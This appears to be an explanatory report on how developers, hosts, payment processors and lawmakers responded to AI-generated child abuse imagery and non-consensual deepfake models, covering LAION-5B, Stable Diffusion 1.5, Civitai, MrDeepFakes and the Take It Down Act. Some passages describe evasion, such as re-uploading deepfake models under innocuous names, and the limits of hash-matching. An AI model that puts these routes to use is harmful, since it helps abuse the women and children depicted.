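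Because possessing CSAM is a crime, the researchers used hashing instead of looking through the pictures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images their analysts have already identified as abuse. If a picture's hash is on such a list, the picture is almost certainly a known abuse image, and nobody has to open it to check.

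The Stanford team's count was a minimum, because hashing can't detect abuse images that no analyst has seen before and the team checked only part of the dataset. Data Phoenix reports the count as 1,008 links to material classed as CSAM or likely CSAM. The figure in heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* is 1,673, perhaps because it includes unconfirmed matches.

### LAION withdraws and cleans the dataset

LAION published its response on 19 December, which SiliconANGLE gives as the date of the Stanford report. According to heise online, LAION immediately took the dataset offline and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

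404 Media found public Discord messages in which LAION's leaders had already acknowledged that their datasets might contain CSAM. One reply to a researcher said they had tried to remove illegal material but had "no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had run its own filters, but it withdrew the dataset only after outsiders published a count.

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group helped with the work. It relied on lists of hashes for known abuse images and for the links to them, which LAION could compare with its own entries without downloading any pictures. LAION removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.5 million entries, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report.

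LAION said only that the new version had no links to suspected CSAM that its partners knew about. The lists could not cover images that nobody had yet identified.

### What LAION could not undo

LAION could not delete other people's copies. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". These people had a strong legal reason to delete it, but LAION could not check whether they did. Many developers had also built smaller training sets from LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group asked these developers to delete the sets or get help cleaning them.

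Cleaning the dataset also did not change any model that developers had already trained. Training adjusts a model's weights a little for each picture, and removing a link from the dataset later doesn't change those weights. The developer would have to train a new model without the abuse images and persuade people to stop using the old one. Google, which used LAION data for the first version of its image generator Imagen, could replace a model on its own servers, but nobody could do that for the copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers.

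Even a model trained on Re-LAION-5B might be able to produce CSAM by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. It is unclear how much the few thousand abuse images among LAION-5B's billions of pictures added to that ability. Removing them was still right, because every use of such an image wrongs the child in it. But the removal was a limited safeguard against new abuse images.

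### Runway removes Stable Diffusion 1.5

The Stanford report therefore also recommended that developers and hosts stop distributing generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel told Fortune that legitimate platforms such as Civitai could stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion.

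The main target was version 1.5, which the company Runway had published. Stanford called it the most popular model for making explicit images. It stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until Thursday 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests Runway was responding to the pressure, but its explanation is also plausible, since the model was almost two years old.

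A copy of the model was back on Hugging Face within nine days. It is listed under a community account and was last updated on 7 September 2024, with a related model from the day before. Its page later showed 2.36 million downloads. The uploader of another Hugging Face copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as an archive of the page that Runway took down and notes that the model is several generations out of date. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page no longer worked, someone replied with a pointer to a copy with the same content.

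Most of these downloads probably had nothing to do with CSAM, because version 1.5 had become a standard part of many people's image software. The removal achieved so little because these ordinary users wanted the model back, somebody restored it for them, and offenders could use the same copy. Runway controlled only its own page. Hugging Face could have refused the new uploads, but it left at least one up.

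### Promises by developers and hosts

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* summarises an earlier study by the Stanford group and Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit. The study found that people could already use open image models to create realistic material for the sexual exploitation of children. In April 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced principles called Safety by Design. Stability AI and Civitai signed up, along with several large developers of closed models.

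Under the principles, developers promise to keep CSAM out of their training data, to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, and to assess a model for child-safety risks before releasing it. Hosts promise to look for and remove models built to produce CSAM. Civitai accepted the principles while it still allowed models of real adults, so its limits were much stricter for children than for adults.

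The principles are voluntary and did not meet some of the Stanford group's requests. Civitai kept hosting variants of Stable Diffusion's first version, including many made for sexual content. The hosts had agreed to remove models made for abuse, which few of their legitimate customers would miss. Withdrawing a popular general model would have been a much greater loss to them. A host's count of blocked uploads also doesn't measure the number of abuse models that offenders exchange in private.

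### Laws on tools made for abuse

Until recently, British law made it a crime to possess a synthetic abuse image but not to possess a model fine-tuned to produce thousands of them.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to close that gap in England and Wales, and parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. A thing can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence could cover a small LoRA file as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

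People have a defence if they didn't know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it. A website that stores such a file for a user is not liable if it didn't know about the file and removes it promptly after finding out. This resembles how GitHub worked in 2019, when it waited for reports, except that a host that knows and does nothing faces a criminal penalty.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do, much like GitHub's rule on projects "designed for" abuse. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore remain legal. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing. Otherwise, a safety tester who produced CSAM to see whether a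 model could do it might be committing a crime.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence did not take effect immediately. The government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as not in force on 25 August. It was also absent from a Ministry of Justice notice of newly active offences, which Powell (2026) summarised in November in *MOJ circular*. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying a Guardian report in October, described adapted models as already banned. Either the offence had taken effect since August, or the article treated it as in force because the Act had passed.

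The European Union has given developers more responsibility. Its ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. That could affect general models as well as tools made for abuse. But it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for an open-weight model, since its users can switch off an output filter. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework.

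### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse material in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that the IWF had found only 13 AI videos in 2024, so nearly all of that year's total must have been still images. If both years' totals cover the same kinds of material, the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply.

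| Period | AI-made images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 (worked out from the 14% rise) | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

The number of images then rose again, with the IWF finding more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for 2025, of 4,512. Girls appeared in 98% of the new images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

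These numbers cover only what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, and one offender with a good model can make thousands of images. They are therefore a poor guide to how many people are involved, and they can't be used to tell whether LAION's clean-up or Runway's withdrawal prevented anything. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-made images at only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the organisation recorded in 2025.

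Reports from children are also rising. InternetUA writes that a British service for removing sexual images of under-18s had received 420 reports of images that children believed to be faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the people responsible may be classmates using an undressing app rather than members of a hidden network.

### Why open developers complied

Developers had a legal reason to act that they did not have with adult deepfakes. Anyone who had downloaded LAION's pictures might be holding illegal images, and could protect themselves by deleting them. Almost everybody also agreed with the demand to remove the images. Even people who made sexual deepfakes of adults often rejected sexual images of children, and the early deepfake group on Discord had banned them in its rules.

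LAION and Runway were also named organisations, unlike the anonymous programmers behind many face-swap projects. They had reputations and partners to lose, and the police could have found them easily.

LAION gave up little in the end by complying. Its dataset was unavailable for eight months, but researchers then got back nearly all of it. Stability AI had lost much more from its broader filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which helped drive users away.

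These reasons all applied to LAION at once, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. The slower response over Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a rough comparison. Runway was also a named company, and people condemned CSAM just as strongly, but possessing the model was legal and many people still used it. Runway took eight months to remove it, and others put it back within days. This one comparison suggests, but can't establish, that condemnation works best when the law supports it and ordinary users lose little.

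### Why a minority carried on

Most people who make CSAM had already decided to break the law, so another ban or the withdrawal of a dataset gave them little new reason to stop. The government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some who sell the results for large profits. Others share written advice on dark web forums. The IWF found one anonymous page linking to AI models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

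Such a group needs a base model, which is already in circulation, and a few members who can adapt it for the rest. It can do this without the cooperation of LAION or Runway. For this reason the Act also targets the connections between offenders. It extends an existing ban on abuse manuals to cover AI-made material and makes it an offence to help run abuse sites, including by writing their code.

There are so many possible offenders that even if almost all of them held back, many others would not. The factsheet cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in Britain have a sexual interest in children. If one in a thousand of them used an adapted model, that would be up to 840 people, and each could make images of many children.

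## Civitai removes models of real people, 2025

In 2024 Civitai promised to remove models built for child abuse, but it kept hosting models of real adults. On 22 May 2025 it banned those too. Journalists had criticised the site over them since 2023, and the ban came the same week Civitai lost its card payments.

### The catalogue before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues first checked that Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders almost always imitated an identifiable person in a photographic style. They then used the site's public data feed to list every model with that tag. They found 34,439, uploaded between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. For ethical reasons they made no images with the models, so they judged each one's purpose from its name, tags and description.

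Some of the "celebrities" were barely known. More than 1,100 models had an Instagram tag, and at least one of these imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. About 14.5% of all the models were tagged "sexy", but only about 120 were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". The number of explicit tags is a poor guide to how people used the models, because uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but did not ban the models, so someone could download a model and make the forbidden images at home.

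Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total by a different method. They counted the add-on files with Civitai's "person of interest" marker and found 33,804 by January 2025, 15% of all add-on files on the site. To identify these people, they gave the names and tags to three language models and kept an answer only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This left 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among the women. The method works only for people with some public record, so it would have missed most private individuals.

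A fairly small group of people supplied the catalogue. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 posted only one, and these single uploads made up 4% of the total. The other half posted the remaining 96%, including one account that posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning users could have slowed the supply. Few uploaders can have been doing it for the tips, since users had given the makers of all these models a total of about 1.5 million Buzz, Civitai's on-site currency, worth roughly $1,500.

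### What Flux changed

To see which base models people were adapting, Hawkins and colleagues collected 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, and left out those that hardly anyone downloaded. They used the names and descriptions to label about 2,080 of the models as deepfakes, 96% of which imitated women. The skew was just as strong among the 100 most downloaded models on Civitai's "Celebrity" list, where 97 imitated a woman, one imitated a man and two covered groups.

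Flux had been available for less than five months when the researchers stopped counting, but it had nearly caught up with Stable Diffusion.

| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA files examined | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Deepfakes among them | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of those deepfakes | 759,049 | 721,705 |

By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux files in the sample imitated real people. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" had jumped in August, when Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. One online tutorial advertised training in as little as 15 minutes.

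The comparison between the two columns is rough because the sample covers only about 10,000 of Civitai's more than 220,000 add-on files. Most uploaders don't seem to put the base model in the name, which limits the sample. The rise in "Celebrity" uploads doesn't depend on that sample.

### Paid requests

From October 2023, Civitai users could also post "bounties", which offered Buzz to whoever best fulfilled a request. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online.

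*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and one person then checked every suspected deepfake by hand. This left 323 requests for a real person's likeness, about 7% of the total, and 289 of them were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, which may be too low a count because the language model rejected very explicit pictures and the researchers could search the sexual requests only by title and description.

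Civitai bounties of all kinds averaged between $5 and $6, far below the $87.50 average for a custom video on MrDeepFakes, though some requesters apparently paid extra outside the system. Most Civitai bounties were for a LoRA file instead of a picture, so one small payment could produce a tool that strangers kept using.

In August 2024, nine months before the general ban, Civitai prohibited bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Civitai's notice for such requests allowed only non-sexual images and told the person shown how to ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. When other users questioned one request, its author claimed to be married to the woman in the pictures. Nobody on the site could check this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

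Civitai seems to have tried harder to protect children than adults. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors. But Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualised depictions of minors in 5.6% of the popular models whose training captions they could read. Even so, the difference in effort suggests that Civitai's weak enforcement over adults was at least partly a choice.

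### The payment processor's demands

Civitai had lost an important supplier before. OctoML ran the image generator on Civitai's site, and 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an investigation in which OctoML executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML dropped Civitai in December 2023, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai added a safeguard against sexual images of children but kept its models of real adults. Its generator was still running in 2025, so Civitai had evidently found computing power elsewhere.

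In spring 2025 the pressure came from a payment processor (a company that handles card payments for websites) that Civitai never named. Civitai first tried to keep the processor by banning depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

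The concessions did not stop Civitai's card processor from leaving. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. The processor left on 22 May, a day earlier than announced. Some users asked why Civitai didn't then bring back the old rules. Civitai answered that other processors had required the new ones before they would begin talks.

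The ban on real people followed the same day. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish the work that week. The ban covered any depiction of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Five days later, a note added to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) welcomed the news and said that all 35,000 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues would be removed.

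### Why a payment company succeeded where critics had not

Civitai also justified the ban by citing the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week. Wagner and Cetinic read the announcement as mainly about complying with regulation. But the first round of rules came before the signing, and the Take It Down Act doesn't explain a ban on harmless pictures of Harrison Ford. The deadline came from the payment talks, though the law may have contributed indirectly by making payment companies more nervous.

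A processor could impose such a deadline because it could stop money from coming in. Civitai told its users it had "months of runway", but it expected to pay its creators less in June. Its critics could only damage its reputation, which matters less to a site whose users mostly come for the models. Journalists and campaigners did obtain smaller changes over the years, and their reporting probably helped alarm the processors. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) credits both the processors and 404 Media's own coverage with the series of new rules.

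The processor also didn't have to show that Civitai had broken any law. According to Civitai, some payment companies treat AI sites as high risk if they let users post sexual material, even when the material is legal and moderated. Unlike a court, a payment company could decline Civitai as a customer without considering each kind of content separately.

Civitai found it harder to change card processors in 2025 than it had to replace OctoML, which supplied its computing power, in 2023. Computing power is much the same whoever sells it, so Civitai could replace OctoML and keep its models of real people. The card processors it approached in 2025 had similar worries about that content, so it could not avoid the demand by looking for a new one. It planned to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers in the meantime, but many ordinary customers would not bother with those. Civitai told users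 that it had to comply "if we want to stay accessible to the wider public". MrDeepFakes was not trying to reach the wider public, and its customers bought tokens with Bitcoin, so a card processor would have had less power over it.

Giving up the models of real people probably also cost Civitai little compared with losing every card payment. The models had earned their makers only about $1,500 in tips over two years, though that figure leaves out anything else the visitors they attracted may have spent. Civitai said the decision "wasn't made lightly", but it had a much larger business to protect.

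Pressure from payment processors is imprecise. The processors objected to fetishes that involve no real person as well as to deepfakes made without consent. People who had made models of their own faces lost them too, because Civitai had no way to verify consent. Civitai said it was working with other companies on a standard for verifying it, which might allow some likenesses to return.

### The archiving drive

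Civitai's users had begun saving models earlier in May, when the company first mentioned the payment problem. They organised the work on Discord, and the effort grew when Civitai announced the ban. On Telegram, members of a channel for making non-consensual pornography urged each other to download as many models as they could. One prolific member complained that the removals "really affect me".

Many of the archivists were too late, because Civitai seems to have cut off access sooner than they expected for everyone except the uploaders, who had been promised "a short period of time" with their own files before deletion. The Discord group had just over 100 members at the end of May, and one told Maiberg that they could not back up "many thousands" of models.

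By July the group had hundreds of members and was still finding lost models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they had put more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, using a program that uploaded them in batches. The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website that matched the deleted Civitai pages with the new copies.

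404 Media found the copies with the help of Wagner and Cetinic, who had supplied a list of the models missing from Civitai. They counted at least 50,000 deleted models of real people. Earlier counts had found about 34,000, but those stopped around the new year. If uploads had continued at December's rate of 2,400 a month, the "Celebrity" tag alone would have covered about 46,000 models by late May, and some uploaders never used the tag.

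### How much survived

If 5,000 of the 50,000 deleted models reappeared, about one in ten survived in public. The true proportion must be higher, because 404 Media could find only what the archivists had listed, and the list was unfinished. Other copies went to different websites or were shared on forums such as 4chan, and many stayed on people's computers. People had downloaded each "Celebrity" model about 430 times on average before the ban, so few models can have been lost entirely.

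The surviving tenth may also have been the part people wanted most. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models made up 0.3% of the catalogue but nearly 10% of its downloads. If the archivists saved well-known models first, they preserved much more than a tenth of what people had been using. The ban would then have helped famous actresses less than little-known women, whose models few people had thought to save.

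But a file that survives somewhere is harder to get than it was on Civitai. The site had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Those visitors could browse by tag, look at sample pictures and come across models of people they had not been looking for. Civitai also ranked the most successful makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. To use the archive, people had to know that it existed and which model they wanted. A few hundred people on Discord and an unknown number of others did. Someone with a passing curiosity about a streamer probably didn't, and may have given up.

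The archived files will also become outdated, because a LoRA works only with the kind of base model it was made for. Each time people move to a better one, somebody has to train the likenesses again. Before the ban, people posted thousands of new likenesses a month on Civitai, where any visitor could find them. A man who wants to make images of a colleague can still train his own LoRA from as few as 20 pictures if he has a suitable computer, so the ban mainly affects people who relied on files that others had made.

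Nobody has measured whether the ban led people to make fewer deepfakes. Maiberg expected it to hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography significantly, but not for long, because uploaders could take their files to Civitai's competitors. They could do so only if the competitors accepted the files.

### Tensor.Art and Hugging Face

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a competing site for sharing image models and generating pictures, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of real celebrities, and it too blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A chokepoint is more useful when it also affects the places people would move to. Reddit had no influence over the sites where members of r/deepfakes went after it closed the forum, but payment processors could put pressure on a whole group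 of commercial websites.

Models of real people had been rare on Hugging Face. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 among the Stable Diffusion and Flux models they examined there, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai. Within a few weeks, the archive made Hugging Face a much larger store of deepfake models. Image models are only a small part of what the site hosts, and the copies were hidden under dull names, so a payment company would have had little reason to notice them.

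It is unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that any model of an identifiable person probably violated it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models, only a ban on sexual content made without consent. The two quote different wording, so they may have read different versions of the policy. Under the narrower wording, a model that can produce both innocent portraits and fake nudes might be allowed until somebody misuses it.

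Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. In a later revision of their paper, Wagner and Cetinic still could not tell how far the company enforced its rules without waiting for complaints. A program could compare the hashes of files on Hugging Face with those in Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, as LAION's partners had searched for known abuse images. Staff could hardly do the same work by hand, since the site's *Models* page listed about 3.2 million models in autumn 2026. Comparing hashes would catch only exact copies, but the archivists were trying to preserve the models unchanged.

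### Civitai after the ban

British visitors lost access to Civitai on 25 July 2025, according to a record of closures linked to Britain's Online Safety Act that Wagner and Cetinic cite. Days later, Civitai's image generator also lost Stability AI's core models.

In October 2025 Civitai (2025) turned Civitai Green, its version without sexual content, into a separate website with its own currency and card payments. The main site still offered sexual images, but users now had to pay for them with a particular type of Buzz. Civitai said Green had "traditional payment options", which suggests that the main site still lacked them five months after the ban. Removing real people had evidently not been enough to satisfy the card companies, which returned only for a site without sexual content.

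Civitai did not retaliate by reversing its ban, and it had little reason to, since it still needed whatever payment partners would accept it. The ban was hard to enforce. Automatic checks can look for the names and faces of celebrities, but as Maiberg pointed out, they can't recognise an ordinary person the system has never seen. That person would have to discover the model and complain. Some old bounties asking for deepfakes of real people, including sexual ones, were also still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. They had collected their data before the general ban, so they couldn't say whether anyone was still posting new ones.

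## MrDeepFakes closes as the Take It Down Act passes, 2025

MrDeepFakes shut down permanently seventeen days before Civitai banned models of real people. It had grown from a refuge for members of r/deepfakes into the largest public site for sexual deepfakes. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, the first federal law against publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), real or synthetic. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tracked three other websites and found more activity after these events than they would have expected without them. They concluded that the abuse had mostly moved. Their figures are fairly good evidence that it grew on those sites, but much weaker evidence that the growth came from MrDeepFakes.

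### The closure and its cause

The House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. The Senate had already passed it and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it, so little doubt remained that it would become law. By Monday 5 May, a notice had replaced the videos and forum on MrDeepFakes. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* quotes the notice, in which the operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had left permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. They said they did not intend to relaunch and warned that any site claiming to be the new MrDeepFakes would be fake.

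The lost data may have mattered as much as the lost provider, since an operator with a complete backup can try another provider. OECD's *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down* puts the site's collection at over 55,000 videos. Members had presumably saved many of them, but the forum's guides, its sellers' reputations and its years of answers to beginners' questions would have been harder to rebuild.

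Nobody has publicly identified the provider or explained why it left. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reported the closure together with the House vote, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro consider a connection between the two plausible but unconfirmed. The provider might well have wanted to withdraw before the bill became law.

Journalists were also investigating who ran the site, and Der Spiegel said in January that it had identified the person responsible as a 36-year-old in Toronto. On 7 May, two days after the closure, CBC News and its partners named a hospital pharmacist in Ontario, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative group and one of those partners, wrote that the site had closed soon after reporters approached the pharmacist for comment, and that this "seems related". Bellingcat was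 judging the effect of its own work, and the operators blamed a provider. Both explanations could be true, because someone who has just been exposed has less reason to look for a new provider.

Card companies had little power over MrDeepFakes, but if the notice was accurate, the site still depended on at least one company that could refuse to serve it.

An Australian court also ordered one of the site's users, Anthony Rotondo, to pay A$343,500 in a case brought by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. He admitted posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. Information Age's *Australian man fined $350k for making AI deepfakes* reports that he posted 12 deepfakes of six women between late 2022 and October 2023. That October the Federal Court of Australia ordered him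 to take all reasonable steps to have the images removed, and it later issued a warrant for his arrest on a charge of contempt. The Star's *Australia court fines man over $200,000 for deepfake porn* (2025) dates the final penalty to September 2025 and gives its value as US$222,000.

The penalty works out to about A$28,600 for each deepfake, enough to frighten most hobbyists if they expected to be caught. But the case took almost two years, and Han and colleagues had counted 1,880 people who uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes, so one penalty gave the others little reason to think they would be next.

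### What the Act bans

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban applies to people who publish intimate images, and platforms where the images appear must remove them.

The criminal ban covers "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the image appears to depict an identifiable person in a sexually explicit way, without that person's consent, and is not a matter of public concern, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. They must also show that the person who posted it meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

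The Take It Down Act makes publication the offence, so it does not cover someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never shows it to anyone, or a programmer who only releases a face-swap program. Tennessee's law on tools and Britain's new offence for AI models that generate child sexual abuse images both apply before anyone has published a picture.

Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the removal duty, which has applied since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the covered platforms as websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user-generated content. They must give people a way to report an intimate image, and must remove the image and any identical copies they know about within 48 hours of a valid request.

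A platform can find identical copies by comparing hashes, as LAION's partners did with known abuse images. But a new deepfake of the same woman is a different image, so she would have to find and report it separately. The duty also does nothing for someone who doesn't know the images exist.

### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Just before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Discord and X, to remind them of it. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or give people no way to submit them. The agency can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

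JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the agency then sent warning letters to a dozen undressing sites. In the letters, the FTC asked each site to get in touch within 48 hours about its plan to comply. A removal duty is poorly suited to these sites because much of the harm comes from making the picture. If a site shows a picture only to its customer, it may have nothing to take down.

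The FTC was still inviting complaints on 23 September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not seem to have sued anyone for breaching the removal duty by then.

Prosecutors have used the criminal ban more visibly. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that an Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing child sexual abuse material and publishing digital forgeries. He had sent deepfakes to at least six women, and one of the deepfakes also went to a victim's coworkers. In May, federal agents arrested two more men accused of publishing thousands of deepfakes of celebrities and private people.

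In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice made its first domain seizures under the Act, taking two addresses that led to a sexual deepfake site. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site. The Americans passed evidence to France under an international cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to Malwarebytes, and found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency from advertising. The man was due to stand trial in Paris in July under French law.

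That site showed more than three times as many people as MrDeepFakes had in late 2023, and a year after MrDeepFakes closed, it still drew four million views a month. The closure of the best-known site thus left other large ones open. The case also shows that an operator abroad is not necessarily safe if the local police are willing to help.

### How Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the aftermath

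Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected posts from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, covering 48 weeks, 23 of them after the House vote. Their data end well before the removal duty began. They downloaded no pictures or videos and withheld the names of two of the three sites to avoid sending them visitors.

Website A is a large forum for sexually explicit material, with a section for deepfakes and other fakes of people who meet some standard of fame. Website B is an image site where users label their own posts, and the relevant labels were "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site was 4chan, where the researchers studied a board for sexual requests. They counted weekly posts on all three sites and, on Websites A and B, newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without a post.

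Simply comparing the weeks before and after the vote would have been misleading, because a whole site may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sections that the event should not have affected. Here these were sections of the same site for other kinds of pornography. If *X₁*, *X₂* and so on are the weekly posts in those sections, the prediction for the deepfake section is

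*w₁X₁* + *w₂X₂* + … + *wₙXₙ*

where none of the weights is negative and they add up to 1. A program chooses the weights that make the mix follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. It then keeps the weights fixed and calculates what the deepfake section would have done afterwards if it had gone on moving with the others.

Suppose 70% of one section's weekly posts plus 30% of another's closely matches the deepfake section's weekly total all winter. If those two sections get 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week in June, the prediction for the deepfake section is 700 + 600 = 1,300 posts. If it actually gets 2,000, the gap is 700.

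A gap can also arise by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They pretended the event had affected each of the other sections in turn and built a synthetic control for that section. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means the section followed its prediction closely before the vote and departed from it afterward. They ranked the sections by this ratio and divided the deepfake section's rank by the number of sections to get the p-value. First place among 27 gives 1/27, or 0.037.

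| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
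| Website B, "Celebrities" | posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

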